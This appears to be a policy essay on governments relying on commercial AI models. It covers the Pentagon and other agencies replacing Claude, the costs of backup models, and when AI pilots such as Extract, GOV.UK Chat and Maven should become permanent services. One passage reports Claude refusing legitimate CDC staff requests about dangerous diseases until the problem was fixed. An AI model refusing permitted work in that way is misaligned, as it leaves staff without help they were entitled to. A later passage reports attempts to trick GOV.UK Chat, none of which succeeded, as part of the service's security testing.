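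The Pentagon had the hardest job replacing Claude, which was part of Maven, a Palantir platform that organises intelligence and other data. Michael told reporters on 10 September that the Maven work had moved to other models months earlier and that the department as a whole was about 90 percent done (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). But people familiar with the work told the BBC that staff were still using Claude for intelligence and operations against Iran in the last days of September. The Pentagon said on 5 October that it had stopped using Claude, more than five weeks after Hegseth's deadline. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University and a former defence official, said the delay showed that these tools "are not just plug and play".

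The order also affected governments it did not cover. UiPath, which sells office automation software, replaced Claude with an OpenAI model as the default for all its public-sector customers in late April, a month after Lin suspended the order. According to UiPath's *Autopilot release notes* (2026), state and local customers could keep using Claude, but they had to turn it back on, and had to contact the company to make it the default again. A city could therefore lose its model because of a dispute in Washington, without either side intending it.

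### Losing control without a quarrel

Most agencies will never fall out with their supplier so publicly. The supplier is more likely to retire the version they use. A company can't patch a Claude model like ordinary software, so an upgrade means a newly trained model that may behave differently, and the agency has to repeat its tests. NASA's two chatbots were listed with Claude Sonnet 3.5, which was already old by February, so they would probably have needed a new model soon even without the ban.

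Built-in safety limits can also interfere with legitimate work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the standard commercial version of Claude, which refused some staff requests, presumably because questions about dangerous diseases can look like misuse. Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. The government later cited the episode against the company, but Lin found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the fix.

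A supplier may decide which public bodies can have its strongest model. Since December, American public-sector security teams have been able to use Claude Mythos 5.2, which finds weaknesses in software, on Amazon's government cloud, but only if they pass Anthropic's vetting. Some of the organisations in an earlier trial reported at least 129,000 verified weaknesses in four months, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). Anthropic didn't publish how serious the weaknesses were or how many had been fixed. Vetting makes sense for a tool that could help attackers, but it means a private company decides which agencies get help with their defences.

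The most ordinary problem is that the company can raise its price. The new Claude agreement replaced a $1 introductory offer with charges for each token, and Gartner analysts say agencies will find such bills hard to predict. A publicly run platform can raise its price too. GSA's USAi was free until September, when GSA introduced a platform fee on top of the cost of use, according to FedScoop's *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*.

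### Protections and their costs

The most useful protection is probably a service that can run on more than one company's model, as StateChat could. This takes more security approvals, testing and engineering, since each model needs its own instructions to work well. A shared platform spreads that work across agencies, but it also allows a model to be removed for all of them at once, as GSA did when it removed Claude from USAi on 27 February. GSA restored the model after Lin's order four weeks later (GSA, 2026). Agencies on the platform still had the other companies' models in the meantime.

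Whether a second model is worth the cost depends mostly on how long the service would take to switch models without one. In an invented example, a service is worth £10 million a year to its users and has a 5 percent chance each year of suddenly losing its model. Without preparation, it would take six months to switch, roughly as long as the Pentagon needed. A second commercial model would preserve 95 percent of the benefit during that time. An open-weight model, which no supplier can withdraw once the agency has a copy, would preserve 70 percent.

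| Preparation | Loss if the model disappears | Average loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | £5 million | £250,000 |
| Open-weight model ready | £1.5 million | £75,000 |
| Second commercial model ready | £250,000 | £12,500 |

The second commercial model is worth up to about £237,000 a year. Testing it might cost £60,000 a year, if experts mark 500 answers at £40 each for each of three new versions, which leaves money for the engineering. Once the second model is in place, the open-weight model helps only if both companies' models disappear at the same time. If the chance of that is 0.5 percent a year, the extra protection is worth about £17,500 a year, which might pay for an annual rehearsal on rented computers but not for permanent servers. If the service could move to another model in a week without any preparation, as many office chatbots probably could, the average loss is under £10,000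 a year and neither backup is worth much.

An open-weight model is worth using when the data can't leave the government's own computers, or when losing every supplier at once would be disastrous. Some open-weight models can still be politically unacceptable, as when Naver Cloud was disqualified in South Korea over a Chinese component.

The fallback only works if the agency can tell whether it is good enough, so the agency needs its own test questions and its own experts to mark the answers. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers already test each new Claude model before approving it, and Anthropic does not supervise those tests. An agency should also keep its conversation records and custom instructions somewhere the supplier doesn't control. Instructions are harder to move than records because engineers tune them to how one model behaves. This is another advantage of keeping the software around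 the models thin, as the Redbox team did.

Notice periods cost less to arrange, though a supplier will want to be paid for keeping an old version running. A contract could require a year's notice before the supplier retires a version or changes its terms of use. But that clause would bind only the supplier, and in 2026 it was the government that gave no notice. A rule that agencies must keep a service running for a fixed period, unless there is evidence of an immediate security threat, would have spared the health department and its staff a sudden shutdown. A president could override the rule, but he would have to do so openly.

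### Should governments build or buy?

There is little official advice on this. Britain's planned guidance, the Digital Sourcing Strategy, has been on hold since Ian Murray paused it in spring 2026. Now that the government has dissolved his department, it isn't clear who would finish it.

The US State Department published a guide for other agencies in July 2026, with StateChat as its example. *State Department Publishes Generative AI Playbook Built Around StateChat Rollout* (Smith, 2026) describes the guide's seven phases for building an AI tool and expanding it. The department had unusually relevant experience, having just replaced the model under a chatbot that thousands of people use. The Pentagon has gone furthest in telling its staff what to buy. Since January, Hegseth has required every AI contract to allow "any lawful use". This prevents suppliers from limiting the Pentagon's lawful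 uses of their AI, but may leave it with fewer suppliers.

People who favour buying argue that commercial models improve faster than any government could match, and they are right about the model itself. At the pace METR has measured, a department that trained its own model would have to keep spending heavily just to stay close. Almost no department should try that for a drafting assistant or a benefits chatbot.

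But fast progress is also a reason not to depend on one company, because the best supplier this year may not be the best next year. Michael himself said that, regardless of its quarrel with Anthropic, the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model, because that model might have fallen behind.

A better model doesn't help much if the government can't connect it to its other systems. One official told DefenseScoop that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription. The official blamed GenAI.mil's lack of tools for building agents and of connections to other software, including email. This is one person's estimate, but a supplier can't fix the problem by releasing a stronger model. The department has to build the connections or pay someone to do it, and owning them will make it cheaper to change models.

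Switching suppliers doesn't help when every good supplier refuses the same use. If all the leading companies barred autonomous weapons, a government that wanted them would have to use an open-weight model or one of its own, even if that model was far behind. The suppliers' limits would then work as a kind of arms control, which some people would welcome and others would see as private companies making defence policy. Congress could settle the matter by writing the limits into law, and OpenAI says it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses.

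## When should a pilot become a permanent public service or enterprise?

A government that makes a pilot permanent commits to paying for staff, computers and security every year, even if it rents the model. As Redbox showed, a tool that works well is not enough to justify this. The government also needs a lasting reason to run the service itself.

### Reasons to keep a service public

Sometimes no company will serve the people who need the service. Scientists could not pay EOSAT's price for Landsat images, and private barge lines refused mixed cargo because they lost money on it. Extract, which turns old planning documents into digital records, could have at most 348 customers, because only that many English authorities are meant to publish planning data. Much of the benefit goes to builders and homeowners who want to know which trees or streets are legally protected, but they would not be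 paying for it. A market may still appear later, as the housing ministry promises in *Extract is here* (MHCLG, 2026) to share more about the technology so that others in the market can build on it.

A natural monopoly is a service that one provider can supply to everyone more cheaply than two could. Suppose it costs £3 million a year to keep a searchable copy of a country's laws up to date, plus 5p for each search. One provider handling ten million searches spends £3.5 million, or 35p a search. Two providers sharing those searches spend £6.5 million in total, or 65p a search. A lone private provider could charge far more than 35p, so governments usually regulate such a service or own it. The economist Harold Demsetz pointed out in 1968 that they could also auction the right to be the only provider to whoever offers to charge the least. But an auction works only if the contract describes the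 service well, and it may leave things out.

Commercial AI models aren't a natural monopoly at the moment. Training one is expensive, but several companies have done it and compete on price. The data that public services need are closer to a natural monopoly, because a second copy would add little. For example, Lex, the Incubator for AI's searchable store of legislation, covers 1.5 million sections of law and works with any company's AI model, according to the team's page *Building better government*.

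A government that pays a company to do a job can still be blamed when it goes wrong. A service that explains tax and benefits has to answer everyone, including people whose questions are expensive to answer, and a minister has to explain its mistakes to Parliament. These obligations favour public control of the service, but they do not require the state to own the model.

The security argument has the same limit. TechRadar's *After DSIT, Britain’s next AI test is sovereignty*, an opinion piece by the founder of the AI company Prem AI, argues that an organisation should be able to keep an essential system running if its supplier, contract or political relationships change. The founder may gain from this policy, but the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic is a good example of the risk he describes. He accepts, however, that Britain does not need to build every layer itself.

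### The case for a public option

A public option is a government service that people can choose instead of a private one. The law professors Ganesh Sitaraman and Anne Alstott made the general case for public options in their 2019 book *The Public Option*, using examples such as public libraries and the postal service. The security writer Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders have argued on similar grounds for publicly developed AI models that are accountable to voters and do not depend on a few companies' commercial interests.

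A public option can help people who never use it by pushing down private prices. Suppose an AI assistant costs £10 per user per month to supply, and a company with little competition charges £25. The government then offers its own for £12. If people think the two are equally good, the company has to cut its price to about £12. If they think the company's product is worth £8 a month more, it can charge £20. That still saves a million customers £60 million a year, although hardly any of them have switched. An evaluation that counted only the public tool's users would miss this saving. However, most of the £60 million is money the company would otherwise have kept. Society gains mainly from the extra people who can now afford an assistant.

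If people think the company's product is worth £13 a month more than the public option, the public option has no effect on its price. This is the main difficulty for a state-built model, which would probably fall behind commercial ones. A public option is also less necessary for keeping prices down while AI prices are falling so quickly. The argument for one would be much stronger if most suppliers merged or left the market, as happened with the American telegraph.

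Another objection is that people may not trust a general assistant controlled by the government to discuss the government's own record. This is less of a concern for a tool that only explains official guidance, since its users want the official answer.

Access to computing power may be a better candidate for a permanent public service than a chatbot, because many university researchers cannot afford enough of it to study large models. A 2025 California law set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster, with a report due by 1 January 2027. The legislature would still have to fund the cluster's construction.

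So far, Britain and the United States have mostly chosen to build public services on companies' models. America.gov, which the US government launched in September 2026 with Google as its technology partner, draws on more than 29,000 official sources to answer questions about benefits and eligibility. It can't yet file applications for users, according to The News International's *US launches America.gov, an AI chatbot for navigating federal services* (2026).

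### Muscle Shoals

The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned enterprise, began as a weapons project. In 1916 Congress gave the president $20 million to secure a domestic supply of nitrates, which the country needed for explosives and imported from Chile. The law required the government to build and run the plants without private partners. Woodrow Wilson chose Muscle Shoals, a stretch of rapids on the Tennessee River in Alabama. The government built two nitrate plants there and started a large dam to power them. The first plant never worked properly. The second had barely finished a test run when the war ended in November 1918.

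In 1921 the War Department invited private offers. Henry Ford proposed to pay $5 million for the nitrate plants, which had cost about $80 million, and to lease the water power for 100 years. He promised to make cheap fertiliser. The House of Representatives voted to accept in 1924, but George Norris, a Republican senator from Nebraska, held up the deal in the Senate. He thought the electricity was the valuable part and the government was about to give it away for a century. Ford withdrew his offer that October.

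Nobody else made an offer that Congress would accept. The dam began generating power in 1925, and the government sold the electricity to the private Alabama Power Company while the argument continued. Norris got bills for public operation through Congress twice. President Calvin Coolidge blocked the first in 1928 by not signing it, and President Herbert Hoover vetoed the second in 1931 because he opposed the government going into business to compete with its citizens. Franklin Roosevelt supported Norris, and on 18 May 1933 he signed the law that created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a government corporation. The TVA had a much wider job than Muscle Shoals, including flood control, river transport, electricity and the development of a poor region.

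By then the original reason for the project had gone. The working nitrate plant used an outdated process, but the dam was worth more than ever. A quick sale in 1921 would have valued the site as a fertiliser business. The delay left a better use possible, but that was partly luck, and the site stood largely idle for more than a decade. In an AI pilot, the model is likely to become outdated, as the nitrate plant did, while checked records and connections to government systems keep their value for longer.

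The TVA was also an early public option. Roosevelt wanted its prices to serve as a yardstick for judging what private companies charged. It first charged households 3 cents per kilowatt-hour for the first 50 kilowatt-hours, against a national average of about 5.5 cents. Wendell Willkie, who ran the largest private power group in the region, complained that the comparison was unfair because the TVA paid no federal income tax, borrowed cheaply and could charge part of the cost of its dams to flood control. He had a point, because a yardstick is useful only if the public body counts all its costs. A free government chatbot has the same flaw if another budget covers its staff and computers. Willkie's group sold its Tennessee electricity business to the TVA and local public bodies in 1939 for about $78 million.

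In a 2014 study of the Tennessee Valley Authority's long-run effects, the economists Patrick Kline and Enrico Moretti found that the region's gains in factory jobs kept growing after federal subsidies ended, while its gains in farm jobs faded. They also estimated that part of the benefit from attracting industry came at the expense of other regions. A public enterprise can therefore help its own region more than it helps the country as a whole.

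Since 1959 the TVA's power business has funded itself by selling electricity and bonds. This protects it from yearly arguments in Congress but also has drawbacks. The TVA planned 17 nuclear reactors, but demand grew more slowly than it had forecast and it has finished only seven. By the mid-1990s its debts had passed $25 billion. The law that created the TVA set no date for Congress to reconsider whether it should exist.

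### ARPANET

ARPANET, the computer network that led to the internet, was publicly run on a less permanent basis. The Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, opened it in 1969 to connect computers at four research sites. By the early 1970s the network was working and growing, and ARPA did not want to spend its research budget on running a utility. It offered the network to AT&T, which ran most American telephones, but AT&T turned it down. AT&T's business was built on telephone calls that held a line open, whereas ARPANET split data into packets that shared lines.

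In July 1975 ARPA transferred operation of ARPANET to the Defense Communications Agency, which ran the military's communications. The two agencies meant the arrangement to last about three years. That summer Telenet, a company founded by the contractor that had built ARPANET's switching computers, opened a commercial network using similar methods. Private firms were therefore willing to enter the market, even though the largest had refused the original network.

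The new operator cared more about security and authorised use than the researchers had, which some of them resented. But it also found the network useful. In 1982 the Pentagon cancelled the network's planned replacement and built its new military data network on ARPANET's technology. In 1983 it moved 68 of ARPANET's 113 switching computers to a separate military network and left the other 45 for research.

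ARPANET closed in February 1990. Its main lines carried 56,000 bits a second, and universities could move to NSFNET, which was already about 27 times faster. No law protected ARPANET, it had few staff of its own, and both groups of users had a replacement. Under those conditions, a pilot can close easily even after 15 years with a public operator.

### Six AI projects that continued

The table gives the latest status of six projects. They are at different stages, and only some are full conversions.

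| Project | What it does | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| Extract | Digitises planning documents | Open to all English planning authorities since June 2026 |
| GOV.UK Chat | Answers questions from official guidance | Open to all users of the GOV.UK app, still "experimental" in August 2026 |
| DBT Assist | Helps trade officials with particular tasks | In use beside Microsoft Copilot in June 2026 |
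| Maven Smart System | Combines military data and helps manage targets | Due to become a funded programme by the end of September 2026 |
| National AI Research Resource | Gives researchers computing power, data and models | Pilot since January 2024; search for a long-term operator began in 2025 |
| Apertus | Openly published Swiss language model | Released in September 2025; initiative funded to 2028 |

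The most detailed evidence is for **Extract**. The Incubator for AI's *Extract evaluation* tested it on 413 documents that councils had already digitised by hand. The documents covered conservation areas, tree preservation orders, and Article 4 directions, which remove the right to make certain changes without planning permission. About two-thirds of Extract's drafts needed only minor edits. Extract placed conservation areas well in 81 to 89 percent of cases but Article 4 areas in only 40 to 58 percent, largely because the Article 4 documents are older and often show land with few landmarks. A Stoke-on-Trent planner told the housing ministry that Extract had been 100 percent accurate on a small sample, but the evaluation's example of a map that Extract couldn't locate also came from Stoke.

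The test may overstate Extract's performance, because documents that councils have already digitised could be easier than the rest. The evaluators also had low confidence in their estimates of time saved, which came from a few users under test conditions. They estimated that a typical council with 600 documents would need 260 hours instead of 515, a saving of about 25 minutes per document. Perhaps 165,000 documents in England are not yet on the national planning data platform. At that rate, digitising them all with Extract would save about 70,000 hours, worth roughly £2 million at £30 an hour.

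That is a one-off saving, and probably an overestimate, since some councils have digital records that aren't on the platform. A permanent team would soon cost more than £2 million. Extract's long-term case therefore depends on what builders and planners gain from better data, or on new kinds of document. In June the ministry was preparing a pilot for legal agreements with developers and for planning conditions. By then 50 authorities were using the tool and it had processed more than 1,000 documents. At 1,000 a fortnight the backlog would take over six years, though more councils using the tool should shorten that. The Incubator's page *Building better planning* lists Extract's phase as "Live". A separate tool, built with Google DeepMind and others to help planners decide on home extensions, is still in early trials with three councils.

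Government Digital Service reports that GOV.UK Chat's accuracy score rose from 76 to 90 percent during development, partly because better models became available. Assessors pass an answer only if it meets all the standards of published guidance, so many of the failures are incomplete answers. The finding that 73 percent of app users thought the tool useful is weaker evidence, because it seems to come from 45 survey responses, which gives a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way.

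Which?'s *Government launches AI chatbot* describes a subtler problem. If someone asks whether they start paying income tax when they earn £12,570 a year, the chatbot says no. An accuracy score would count this as correct, since tax starts just above that amount, but the answer could mislead someone who wants to know when deductions will begin.

The team opened Chat to app users on 26 March 2026 without publicity and launched it officially on 14 May. Between those dates, more than 7,800 people asked over 15,000 questions, according to Hargrove's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* reported 563,000 registered app users, so about 1.4 percent had tried Chat. In August, the Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) still described the tool as experimental. That label lets the team change Chat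 more freely, but nobody has told users whether Chat will last.

**DBT Assist** began as the Department for Business and Trade's copy of Redbox. In February 2025 about 200 people were in the trial and 50 used it each day, according to *DBT*, the department's transparency record. The trial was due to end on 31 March, with support for another month while senior leaders decided on its future. They kept it, and in June 2026 a minister listed it with Copilot among the tools approved for staff, according to Parallel Parliament's *Department for Business and Trade* (2026).

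The department had a need that general office assistants did not meet. Its investment advisers used to copy company records by hand from Data Hub, its customer database, into the chatbot. The team built a secure connection between the two, using an open standard called the Model Context Protocol and the department's existing log-in system. Other AI tools in the department can use the same connection (Mills and Chernbumroong, *Using single sign-on and MCP to safely connect AI to live government data*, 2026). If Copilot can one day do the chatbot's other work, the department could close the chatbot and keep the connection. The team reports less manual work but gives no figures for time saved. The Treasury also runs its own tool, HMT-GPT, alongside Copilot (Parallel Parliament, *Treasury*, 2026).

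Project Maven shows how a long-running project gets a permanent budget. The Pentagon started it in 2017 to find objects in drone footage, and Palantir's Maven Smart System grew out of that work. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how responsibility moved between Pentagon offices. From 2022 one office paid for the licences while another produced the models that interpret satellite and drone images. By March 2026 every regional combat command was using the system, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

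On 9 March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a programme of record by the end of September. A programme of record has its own line in the defence budget and a place in the department's multi-year spending plan. Feinberg wrote that the change would turn Maven "from a promising initiative into an enduring, joint, and fully supported capability" (DefenseScoop, 2026). A former senior defence official complained to DefenseScoop about a lack of transparency.

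The order moved all oversight to the Pentagon's AI office, but the software still belongs to Palantir. According to The Business Standard's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*, the status locks in long-term use of the company's technology. The Pentagon could replace Claude without closing Maven, but replacing Palantir would be much harder because commanders everywhere have built their work around its interface. Converting a pilot this way gives a private company a long-term customer as well as giving the public programme a permanent budget.

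**The National AI Research Resource** has a small budget for the size of its plan. In January 2023 a task force created at Congress's request recommended spending $2.6 billion over six years to give American researchers access to computing power, data and software. A year later the National Science Foundation began a two-year pilot with other federal agencies and 25 private and non-profit partners, many of which contributed computing time or access to models. The pilot has supported several hundred research projects.

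In 2025 the foundation invited bids to run a permanent operations centre, offering up to $35 million over five years. That is at most $7 million a year, compared with about $430 million a year in the task force's plan. The comparison is a little unfair because the $35 million pays for coordination and not for computers. But a service that depends on donated computing can shrink whenever a donor withdraws support. Members of Congress introduced a bill to give the resource a legal basis in 2023 and again in 2025.

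**Apertus** is the closest of the six to a publicly owned model. Two Swiss federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released it in September 2025 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They trained it on 15 trillion tokens from more than 1,000 languages, with about 40 percent of the tokens not in English, and published the weights, training methods and data recipe. The national telecoms company Swisscom offers it to business customers.

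Apertus is valuable because researchers can inspect how it was trained and a Swiss public body can run it without asking a foreign company. It is not a frontier model, and its developers compared it mainly with other open models. The universities' governing board is funding the wider Swiss AI Initiative from 2025 to 2028, so someone will have to decide whether to train successors when that funding ends. If they decide not to, anyone who has downloaded Apertus can keep using it, though it will fall further behind the frontier.

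### Four legal forms

| Form | Where the money comes from | Who answers for it | How easily it closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department service (GOV.UK Chat, Extract) | A share of the department's yearly budget | A minister | Very easily, by ministerial decision |
| Defence programme (Maven) | Its own line in the defence budget | Defence officials, to Congress | With difficulty, once units and contractors depend on it |
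| Government corporation (TVA) | Customers, and often borrowing | A board, under a law | Usually only with a new law |
| Research consortium (Apertus) | Fixed-term grants and members' contributions | The member institutions and the funder | Easily, when the grant ends |

A department service is quick to set up and flexible, but it depends on whoever runs the department. When the British government broke up DSIT in July 2026, the Government Digital Service had to move to another ministry. The government also renamed the trade department, according to the official fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, so DBT Assist now has the department's old initials in its name. In September, ministers admitted that parts of DSIT still had no new home, according to *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026).

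The same reorganisation created the OneGov Delivery Agency, which will run services such as civil service recruitment and pensions at arm's length from ministers. Such an agency might suit a permanent AI service better than a policy department would, because its main job is to keep services running.

A separate budget line protects a programme's money from being diverted to other priorities. It also gives contractors and their allies something to defend, as Clinch River's did. A government corporation has the most independence, but it needs something to sell. GOV.UK Chat could not reasonably charge people for asking about their benefits. A public computing service could charge universities and departments for what they use, so a corporation would make sense there.

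A research consortium suits a model whose success is uncertain, because it ends by default and leaves its results behind. It is less able to run a service that people rely on every day, since researchers move on to new questions and their grants rarely pay for a help desk.

### The yearly bill

Keeping GOV.UK Chat running takes a lot of testing and monitoring, as well as paying for Claude. The Government Digital Service describes automatic tests against questions with known answers, checks by subject experts, continuous monitoring of live conversations, and deliberate attacks on the system by specialists from the AI Security Institute and the Incubator for AI. The team also tests each new model before adopting it, and better models have sometimes been slower. Answers took an average of 10.7 seconds in the pilots, which users found acceptable, though they wanted faster answers.

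As an invented example, suppose a public chatbot needs 15 staff at £90,000 each, or £1.35 million a year. It changes models twice a year, and each change costs £100,000 for experts to mark 1,000 answers at £40 each and for engineers to adjust the system. Security testing and monitoring cost £250,000 a year. These fixed costs total £1.8 million a year, and computing adds 2p per question.

| Questions a year | Computing | Total cost | Cost per question |
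|---|---|---|---|
| 112,000 | £2,000 | £1.8 million | £16 |
| 1 million | £20,000 | £1.82 million | £1.82 |
| 5 million | £100,000 | £1.9 million | 38p |

The first row uses GOV.UK Chat's actual rate of use in the seven weeks before its official launch, which probably understates later use because the team had not advertised the service. If a good answer is worth £1 to the user and the state together, the service needs about 1.8 million questions a year to break even. Falling token prices would barely change that number, since staff account for most of the cost. Wider use, or sharing one team across several services, would do much more to help the service break even.

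Security costs also grow with use. In the two pilots, users made 508 recorded attempts to trick GOV.UK Chat into giving inappropriate or harmful answers, nearly 2 percent of all questions. None succeeded, but with a sample that size the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.6 percent. At five million questions a year, there would be around 96,000 attempts, and up to 570 might succeed. Attackers on a permanent public service may also be more skilled than people who joined a pilot. Most successful attacks would be embarrassing rather than dangerous, but the service would still need a team to find them.

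### A date for looking again

Permanent should mean that a service has no planned end, and it can still have a date on which someone checks whether its reason holds. The best interval depends on how fast that reason might disappear. If a review costs R, the service costs C a year, and there is a chance h each year that the service becomes pointless, then reviewing every T years costs R ÷ T a year. A pointless service runs on for half an interval on average before the next review catches it, which wastes about h × C × T ÷ 2 a year. The total is lowest when

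T = √(2R ÷ hC)

For the invented chatbot, with C at £1.9 million and a review costing £100,000, the best interval between reviews is about nine months if h is 20 percent, 17 months if it is 5 percent and just over three years if it is 1 percent. A drafting assistant therefore needs a review at least once a year, while a store of legislation can go much longer without one. The formula leaves out the harm that closing a service does to its users, so a service that nobody renews should wind down over a year instead of stopping the next day.

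The reason for making a pilot permanent should determine what each review examines. For Extract, the review should check how many documents remain and whether planners use the data. For DBT Assist, it should test on a fixed set of examples whether Copilot can now do the same tasks with the same records. For Maven, it should estimate the cost of moving to another supplier before the contract is up for renewal. The TVA's managers could always find new work for it, and the managers of a successful AI service will too, so somebody who doesn't run the service should write the review.
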